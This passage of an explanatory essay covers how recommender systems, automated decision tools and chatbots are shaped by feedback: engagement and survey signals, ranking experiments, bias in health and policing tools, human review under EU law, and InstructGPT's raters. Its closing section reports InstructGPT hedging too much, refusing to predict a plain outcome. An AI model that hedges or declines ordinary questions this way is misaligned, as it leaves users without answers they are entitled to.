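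An operator can also try different questions until one produces the answers it wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that operators can use an innocuous question to justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. The correlation might show that users share the company's concerns, but if Facebook rejected other questions because the answers disagreed with its existing measures, the survey does not independently support those measures.

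### Surveys about the whole experience

In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, giving more weight to exchanges between people, such as comments. Facebook said it wanted to improve users' lives, so it also checked whether the change affected satisfaction and well-being. In one test against a holdout group, the change increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users and a six-month holdout group.

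Facebook later reversed part of this approach. In 2021, it stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares.

Experiments often detect no effect on well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 in each group for an effect of 0.01. Only the largest platforms can run tests that large for every change they consider.

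A small average effect may also hide a larger effect on some users. A 1% change across all users could be a 10% change for a tenth of them, such as people with an eating disorder who see many diet videos. Answers to narrower survey questions are easier to shift. When Instagram hid like counts, for instance, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, though general well-being did not change.

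### Measuring value from a button few people press

Another approach uses a rare but clear signal to interpret common, ambiguous ones. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), Milli, Belli and Hardt applied it to Twitter notifications that suggested tweets. Most users never pressed the "See less often" button on these notifications, but pressing it was strong evidence that a user didn't value the notification. The researchers used the button as an anchor, a signal whose meaning they assumed, to infer what clicks, replies and other actions indicated about value to the user.

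Suppose that users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and never on those they do. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then they don't value a tenth of those notifications. There would therefore be a 90% chance that a user valued a notification they replied to.

This calculation fails if an action also changes how likely people are to press the button. Users often click on a notification to find out whether they want it, and press the button if they don't. Suppose users who click then press the button on 5% of unwelcome notifications, rather than 2%. If they press it on 1.5% of all the notifications they click, 30% of those notifications were unwelcome. An operator who used the 2% figure would conclude that 75% were.

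Milli and colleagues encountered this problem with real data. Before taking any behaviour into account, their model assumed that users valued half of all notifications. At first, it estimated that a clicked notification had a 32% chance of being valued, so clicking seemed to be evidence against value. Once the model accounted for people clicking on a notification before judging its value, the estimate rose to 65%. The estimates for other behaviours were 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link and 93% for replying.

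The method requires the anchor to carry information about value whatever else the user does. The anchor must also come last, so that pressing it doesn't affect the other actions, and a press must be equally conclusive whatever the user did beforehand. To estimate how often people click on things they value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. These are rough guesses, and the researchers warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may increase clicks without increasing value.

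The later study of X, in which replies hardly matched people's values, also casts doubt on the high figure for replies. This model would treat someone who answers a tweet angrily but never presses "See less often" as a satisfied user. Milli and colleagues mainly checked whether the estimates were in a sensible order. They suggest stronger tests, such as asking users why they acted as they did and comparing the estimates with survey answers.

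### User controls

Controls let users tell the system what they want without waiting for a survey, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. A court case in Massachusetts revealed that when Meta let users choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did, and when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. The two figures would be the same if everyone had a firm preference and acted on it, so leaving a setting alone is weak evidence that a user is happy with it.

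The few users who do use controls provide useful information. Meta has found that some users like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of content, but a ranking based on likes would show them more of it. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and used the model's predictions in ranking. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

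This works because the operator treats a few people's complaints as evidence of what others would dislike. It also gives those few people influence over everyone else's feed, which some use strategically, for example by reporting posts they disagree with. Platforms respond by limiting how much any one person's feedback counts or by giving users trust scores.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Most of the evidence so far comes from the platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative rankings without the platforms' cooperation. They recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The experiment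 ran for about six months around the 2024 presidential election.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control group, which kept the normal feed, or to one of five rankers. A panel of experts picked three of the rankers in a competition, and the research team chose the two that promote "bridging" posts. The table gives the effects on polarization and reported experience in standard deviations. Polarization here means the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely (p < 0.05) if the ranker had no effect.

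| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
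| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, whereas in the United States it has been widening by about 0.6 points a year. The experiment could not change feeds on phones, and creators had no reason to adapt to rankings that so few people saw. Stray and colleagues therefore expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. This is reasonable but untested, and creators might also learn to imitate bridging posts.

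Participants' experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of whether they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content they thought bad for the world. The evidence for this change is stronger than for the fall in polarization, because the estimate is about three times its standard error, compared with just over twice for polarization. The researchers planned to examine ten main outcomes, so the polarization result could more easily be due to chance.

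Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline in experience. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, suggests that news about the other party may be depressing, and adds that the team had little chance to test the rankers on users beforehand. Both rankers also inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow.

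Well-being hardly changed, with an estimated difference of −0.003 standard deviations. Given the uncertainty in this estimate, an average effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. News knowledge did not improve either, even among people whose feeds contained more news.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 3 minutes a day on X on their computers, so the rise was around 11%. These averages are supposed to cover all five rankers, but they are almost identical to the figures for the two bridging rankers alone, so they may not represent the other three. Diverse Approval, for example, reduced time on X by half a minute. The results still suggest that X's ranking wasn't maximizing the time users spent, and that a platform could make some changes like these without losing business.

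The experiment also shows why a feed has to be judged on more than one kind of value. A less hostile electorate benefits everyone, including people who never use social media. But if Add News makes users' experience a little worse, an operator who adopts it is asking them to accept that for others' sake.

### Sliders and written requests

Operators could also ask users for general principles and apply them to every post. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed that works this way, using the same 19 basic values as the later study of X. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The feed multiplies each score by its slider setting, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their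 totals.

The researchers tested whether people could tell the new ranking from X's own when they saw both side by side without labels. In the first experiment, 141 people compared their usual feed with one ranked by a single value important to them, and picked the right one in 76.1% of trials. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves and were right 63.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the second result is consistent with people recognizing their feed in about 27% of trials and guessing in the rest. They did better when they moved only one slider (72.6%) than when they moved several (61.5%).

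The order of posts in the new feeds barely correlated with X's order (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. The sliders changed the feed, and the experiments measured whether people recognized the result and how hard the sliders were to use. They did not measure whether people preferred the new feed or were better off after a month. The new feeds also drew on posts that X had already selected.

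In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) gave users even more choice by building a browser extension with 78 values that people can combine to re-rank X as they browse. From studies with 12 and 257 people, they concluded that users' needs vary enough to require a large library of values. But people who join a study of feed controls are probably more interested in them than most users. If under 1% of users will turn on a setting that hides like counts, few are likely to configure 19 sliders, let alone choose among 78 values.

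Written requests could make this easier. A user could ask a language model for posts that express caring, but only when the subject is politics, a condition users can't set with the 19 sliders. Participants in the 2024 workshop thought such an assistant might increase the use of controls, but doubted that people who ignore a button would write full sentences. The assistant would also need to know enough about each post to carry out the request.

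Users of the social network Bluesky can subscribe to different ranking algorithms, and outside tools such as Graze let them build their own feeds. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let people on Bluesky and related apps create customized feeds. The project should help show how many people want this control when an ordinary service offers it.

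### Whether retention is a fair test of value

Operators usually judge all of these alternatives by whether users keep coming back, and some chatbot developers also track daily return. Retention has advantages over clicks. At Facebook, it revealed harm from clickbait that had not shown up in a month of data, and opening an app is usually a more considered choice than watching the next video.

But people can return to a product for reasons other than its value to them, such as habit or the fear of missing out that kept some students on TikTok. A change that strengthens either will raise retention whether or not it helps anyone. Retention can also fall when a product helps people, because someone who learns to fix a tap from one good video has less reason to come back than someone still looking.

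The period over which retention is measured matters too. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey question that Meta designed to predict whether users would return the next day. It asks how likely they are to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. The answers predicted next-day return better than likes and other engagement, and better than answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests. Ranking with a model that predicts the answers improved retention in a 14-day test. But Facebook's quality terms took much longer than 14 days to show a benefit, and a feed that increases next-day return may still lose users within two years.

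People's answers to the new question had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers about whether videos were worth their time. Where the two differ, Meta's question gives more weight to whether people return. This makes the survey less useful as a check on the company's goals, because if an operator chooses its questions for their ability to predict retention, good answers can't show that retention is good for users.

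A fairer test would be to ask a random sample of users, some months after a change, whether they are glad of the time they spent on the platform. The sample should include people who have left, since retention metrics count every departure as a failure, even when the person got what they came for. The operator would also have to keep the answers out of the ranking function and team targets, or staff would soon have a reason to optimize for them too.

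## Human review of automated decisions about people

A user who dislikes a feed can adjust it, complain or leave. People who need a loan, medical care, bail or benefits have fewer options, and the systems that affect them usually learn from someone else's feedback. A bank, hospital or court chooses what its system predicts, and much of the data comes from its past decisions. Its staff then accept or reject the system's recommendations, and many laws rely on them to catch its mistakes.

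### Choosing the outcome to predict

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial tool for this. Its stated purpose was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It did not use race as an input.

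The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider the programme for their patients who scored above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients were also sicker at the same score by other measures, including blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

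A check of the tool's accuracy would have missed this, because Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, time away from work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A tool that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

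To isolate the effect of the outcome being predicted, the researchers trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only that outcome. The table describes the patients that each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
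| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A model that predicted illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group and was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The tool's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the predicted outcome to an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

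These results are strong evidence that the choice of outcome caused most of the bias, but they don't show that patients became healthier. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a hospital wants to enrol the people the programme would help most, who may not be the sickest.

Doctors did little to correct the tool. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. The doctors may have considered things that the simulation left out, but training the tool to predict a different outcome would have raised the share of Black patients far more than their review did.

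### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Past decisions therefore determine which outcomes appear in the data. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 people with no credit history apply for loans. Loan officers approve only the 100 who bring a convincing letter from an employer, and 95 of them repay. The lender's database records the repayments but not the letters. A model trained on it will predict that 95% of applicants without a credit history repay, and may recommend approving them all. If only 70% of the other 900 would have repaid, the repayment rate for the whole group would be 72.5%. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal this, because the lender never lent to the other 900.

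The error can also go the other way. If the officers had refused all 1,000, the model would have to extrapolate from applicants who did have a credit history. If it then recommended refusal and the officers agreed, next year's data would have the same gap. A wrongly refused applicant never appears in the records as a mistake, so the lender could misjudge people without a credit history for decades.

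One solution is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. If it approved 90 of the 900, it would find that about 63 repaid and 27 defaulted. The lender would lose money on the defaults in exchange for this information. Courts have less freedom to experiment with people who may be dangerous, but they can learn from differences between judges. If courts assign cases to judges at random, the people a lenient judge releases provide evidence about some of those a strict judge would detain, but not about people every judge would detain.

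Randomizing the advice instead of the decision avoids part of the problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai report a trial that randomized whether a judge saw a pretrial risk tool's recommendations. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the tool, the judge releases 560 people who then stay out of trouble. With it, the judge releases 580. The groups are alike on average, so about the same number in each would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge therefore imposed cash bail needlessly on about 20 fewer people in the second group, though nobody can tell which people they were.

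In the real trial, the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. The trial tested one tool, and language models have improved since, so the comparison with the judge may not hold for newer systems.

### The loop in predictive policing

Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, and send patrols there. The software learns from recorded crime, which depends partly on where police were looking. Obermeyer and colleagues cite policing as another example of biased outcomes in data, since measured crime also reflects heavier scrutiny of some groups.

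Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but because of past patrols the police have recorded 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. Each day, the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one crime wherever it goes. After 100 days, the police have recorded 160 crimes in North and still 40 in South, so North's share has risen from 60% to 80%. The software also seems to be working well, because the patrol found a crime every time the software sent it out.

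If the police instead divided patrol days in proportion to recorded crime, North would get 60 of the next 100 days and South would get 40. The totals would then be 120 and 80. North's share would stay at 60%, so the original error would neither grow nor disappear.

A lender knows which applicants have no repayment record, but police data contain no entry for a crime that nobody recorded, so a model can rate an unpatrolled street as safe. Police can reduce this error by dividing the number of crimes that patrols find by the number of days they patrolled. With proportional patrols, both districts would then have the same rate of one crime per day of patrol. But if the software never sends patrols to South, police cannot calculate a new rate there. Crimes reported by residents depend less on patrols, though people in some neighbourhoods may be less willing to call the police.

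### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

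The word "solely" creates a loophole. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that, read literally, the article would not apply if a human merely approved whatever the system recommended. European data protection authorities have responded that the human involvement must be meaningful, not token. Green found that policies with this requirement generally expected reviewers to understand the system, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree, but none defined "meaningful" precisely.

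In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Companies therefore can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having one calculate the score and another refuse the loan. Courts still have to decide how heavily a particular lender relied on a score.

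Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a high-risk system keeps learning while in use, Article 15 requires its developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as happens in the policing loop.

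None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before these dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring system without ever having to comply with Article 14.

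The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

### How well reviewers catch errors

These laws assume that reviewers can recognize a bad recommendation. Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine its output less carefully. A person may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Green reports that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

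Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen job applicants using AI recommendations, some of which were racially biased (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). Participants saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one unqualified candidate whose inclusion helped disguise the study's purpose (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

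People who had no AI help, or help from a neutral AI, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people followed the preferences of a moderately biased AI and chose a severely biased AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they never reject an applicant without human review. If real recruiters behave like the participants, this review offers applicants little protection from a biased tool.

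*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one person from each pair of real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to return. Participants earned more if they picked fast workers or trustworthy borrowers.

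One group decided alone. Another had recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. A third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led participants to favour men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the existing preference for Germans.

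These professionals relied on the AI much less than Wilson's participants did. Even when the AI strongly favoured one candidate, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. But this weak reliance still changed whom they preferred, so low agreement with the AI is poor evidence that reviewers are filtering out bias.

Some deciders may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it, though, because they earned money by predicting performance and the generic AI was more accurate (91% in hiring, against 85% for the fair one). The experiment therefore did not test only whether people could recognize discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, which suggests that people could also knowingly accept discrimination at work.

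Better information about the system doesn't reliably help. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations, even wrong ones. Wrong recommendations can also mislead experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

When reviewers disagree with a system, they are often wrong. Judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires on average. That study was observational, so the managers may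 have differed in other ways.

Two child welfare cases are more encouraging. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. The child protection trial in Colorado also had good results, and workers there could read the new allegations, which the model didn't use. Reviewers probably have the best chance of improving on a system when they have relevant information that it lacks, and enough time and authority to act on it.

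*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that tools for bail and sentencing have had at most modest effects so far. One reason may be that judges heed them less over time. A study in Kentucky found that judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first, then drifted back towards their old habits.

### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that such rules can do harm as well as fail. People can't reliably provide the protection the rules are meant to ensure, but the rules still reassure officials and the public. An agency can then adopt a system that nobody would trust to act alone, and blame the reviewer if the system hurts someone.

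One of Green's examples is a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigators and said the technology had not failed. The investigators did make mistakes, but Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to deploy such an unreliable system.

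Another example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will commit further offences. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to look at them if they aren't allowed to change any.

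A defender of the court could reply that judges routinely weigh evidence without being bound by it. A score might properly change one defendant's sentence and make no difference to Loomis's. This removes the contradiction, but it assumes that judges can tell how much a score has influenced them. Green cites experiments in which people, including judges, gave risk more weight after seeing a score, often without realizing it.

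Removing the human reviewer could be worse than keeping one. In the bail trial, algorithms alone did worse than the judge. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable when an application is ambiguous. Green also wants to keep human judgement in many decisions, but he objects to treating a reviewer's presence as a reason to approve a system.

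Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing any algorithm it wants to use for high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to approve the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. He would ban some uses outright, because even a perfect reviewer can't fix a system whose purpose is unjust.

In Colorado, a tool with a doubtful training signal helped children when people reviewed its scores. This result is consistent with Green's position because it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce, but few of them run randomized trials. Requiring such evidence would delay some good tools, leaving in place human decisions that may be worse. That delay is easier to justify for decisions about jail or child removal than for sorting routine applications.

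His criticism applies more strongly to GDPR Article 22 than to the AI Act. Under Article 22, human involvement in a decision can determine whether the person affected is protected at all. The AI Act combines oversight with separate requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, so a developer can't satisfy it just by adding a reviewer.

### What overrides teach a system

An agency that logs its reviewers' decisions can use them to retrain its system or measure the system's accuracy. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer opens 200 random recommendations and catches 10 of the 20 errors in them.

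| | Decisions | Errors | Errors corrected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened by the reviewer | 200 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Never opened | 800 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The log contains 10 corrections in 1,000 decisions. If the agency assumes that every unchanged recommendation was right, it will report an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 10%. A less attentive reviewer would make fewer corrections, so the reported rate would be even lower. If the agency also trains the next version on the final decisions, the 90 uncorrected errors will go into the data as correct answers.

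Recording which cases the reviewer opened would help. The agency could then divide 10 corrections by 200 cases and get an error rate of 5%. To account for the errors that the reviewer saw and missed, it also needs the reviewer's catch rate:

true error rate = corrections / (cases opened × catch rate)

Planting cases with known errors is one way to estimate the reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer caught 20 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 0.5 and the formula would give the correct answer, 10%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and the reviewer doesn't know which cases are tests.

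The formula also assumes that every override is right. Suppose the reviewer wrongly changes 5% of the 180 sound recommendations they open. That adds 9 overrides, for a total of 19, so nearly half of the overrides the system learns from are wrong. The final decisions now contain 90 + 9 = 99 errors, just one fewer than without review.

As with the US immigration detention tool, an override shows that a reviewer rejected the system's output, but not why. The reviewer may have spotted an error, had information that the system lacked, followed a different policy or been prejudiced. A system trained on judges' overrides of release recommendations could learn to treat Black defendants more harshly.

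Some overrides also prevent the court from checking whether they were right. The court can find out whether someone offends after a judge releases them against a tool's advice, but not whether someone detained against its advice would have offended if released. A log of overrides and later offences will therefore contain plenty of evidence against lenient judges but very little against strict ones.

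Many agencies send reviewers only the cases the system is least certain about. This is a sensible way to catch errors when staff have little time, but it means nobody checks the system's confident mistakes. An agency would need to also review some randomly chosen cases to estimate how common those mistakes are.

### Other ways to find errors

Agencies have at least four ways to learn what routine review misses.

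| Method | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | An estimate of errors among all decisions, including accepted ones | Errors that auditors are also prone to make |
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | A human opinion that the system has not influenced | Which of the two is right when they disagree |
| Appeals | Facts from the person affected | Errors in a person's favour, and people who don't appeal |
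| Later outcomes | Evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion | Outcomes that the decision prevented or left unobserved |

In a random audit, someone thoroughly investigates a random sample of decisions, including ones no reviewer opened. If 10% of decisions are wrong, an auditor who catches every error would find about 10 in a sample of 100, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Examining 400 cases would halve that margin. If the auditor caught only half the errors, the estimated error rate would be about 5%, and a larger sample would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

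Two auditors who work separately can estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose each finds 10 errors in the same 200 cases, and 5 are on both lists. Each auditor has caught half of the errors that the other found, which suggests a total of 20, including 5 that both missed. But this works only if missing an error is no more likely for one auditor when the other has missed it. If the system's recommendation misled both in the same way, they might have 8 errors in common, and the estimated total would fall to 12.5.

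Reviewers can avoid this influence by recording their own judgement first. Green considers this one of the more promising ways to improve oversight, and cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's suggestions better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing them. But the reviewer then has to do all the work that the system was supposed to save. An agency could require it for a random sample of cases and for every case where a mistake would be very serious. Judging first doesn't remove reviewers' existing prejudices, and they may still defer to the system once they see its answer.

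Appeals are the only one of these methods that gives the affected person a say. An applicant may know that a debt in the file belongs to someone else, which no auditor could learn from the file alone. But the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of error. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are wrongful refusals and 40 are wrongful approvals. If one in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals and wins, the agency will learn of 6 errors. Few people will appeal a mistake in their favour. Green adds that appeals come only after the harm, can be slow, and depend on people having the knowledge and means to use them. People still deserve a chance to contest decisions about them, so these are reasons to make appeals easier and not to use them as the main check on accuracy.

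Later outcomes can show that the reviewer and the system were both wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues' interviewees complained that they got too little feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. But some outcomes take years to appear, and the decision may have changed them. If a care programme keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, the records will look as though the system raised a false alarm. A randomized trial like the one in Colorado avoids this problem.

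For an agency with a small budget, the best first step is probably a random audit in which experienced staff judge each case before seeing the system's recommendation. This covers accepted decisions, limits the system's influence on their judgment and needs only a sample of cases. The audit should also compare groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends checking whether reviewers defer to a system more for some groups of applicants than for others, a difference that an overall error rate would hide.

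Comparing groups can reveal problems that no single case shows. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that transcribes interviews and then evaluates the transcripts. If it transcribes some applicants' speech less accurately, their evaluations will suffer. A recruiter who notices a garbled transcript can ignore that evaluation and assess the applicant independently. But only someone monitoring the whole system can see that the errors are concentrated in one group and switch the evaluation off.

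## Who rates language models and what they are told to reward

The raters who help train a chatbot seldom meet its users. They choose between replies to prompts that other people wrote, and their choices affect conversations they never see. The developer has to decide which raters to hire, what instructions to give them and what to do when they disagree.

### The InstructGPT raters

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked between four and nine replies to each of the others. Ranking nine replies produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so a small team could generate a lot of data.

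In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked replies to prompts. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time on both. They also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech for. This last question was a partial substitute for hiring by demographic group, which the researchers could not legally do.

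The test favoured people who already judged replies much as OpenAI's researchers did. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a voluntary survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none were 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The prompts were over 96% English and came mainly from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues therefore say they aligned the model to a particular group's preferences and not to "human values".

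### What the instructions rewarded

OpenAI asked raters to consider whether a reply was helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful reply follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful one is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm and doesn't damage property, the environment or important institutions.

These criteria can conflict. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note, and one reply is a convincing note while the other declines. A rater would probably choose the note under the training instructions and the refusal under the evaluation instructions. The researchers put helpfulness first in training because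 the alternative meant deciding when a model should refuse, which they left for later work.

The evaluation instructions also allowed raters to make an exception and prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless reply if it was much more helpful and did not involve a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Each rater had to decide what counted as "much" and "slightly".

Even a neutral-sounding instruction can change a model's character. OpenAI told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, a pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed would very likely explode, but when asked what would happen, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were unpredictable to say.

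### How often raters agreed

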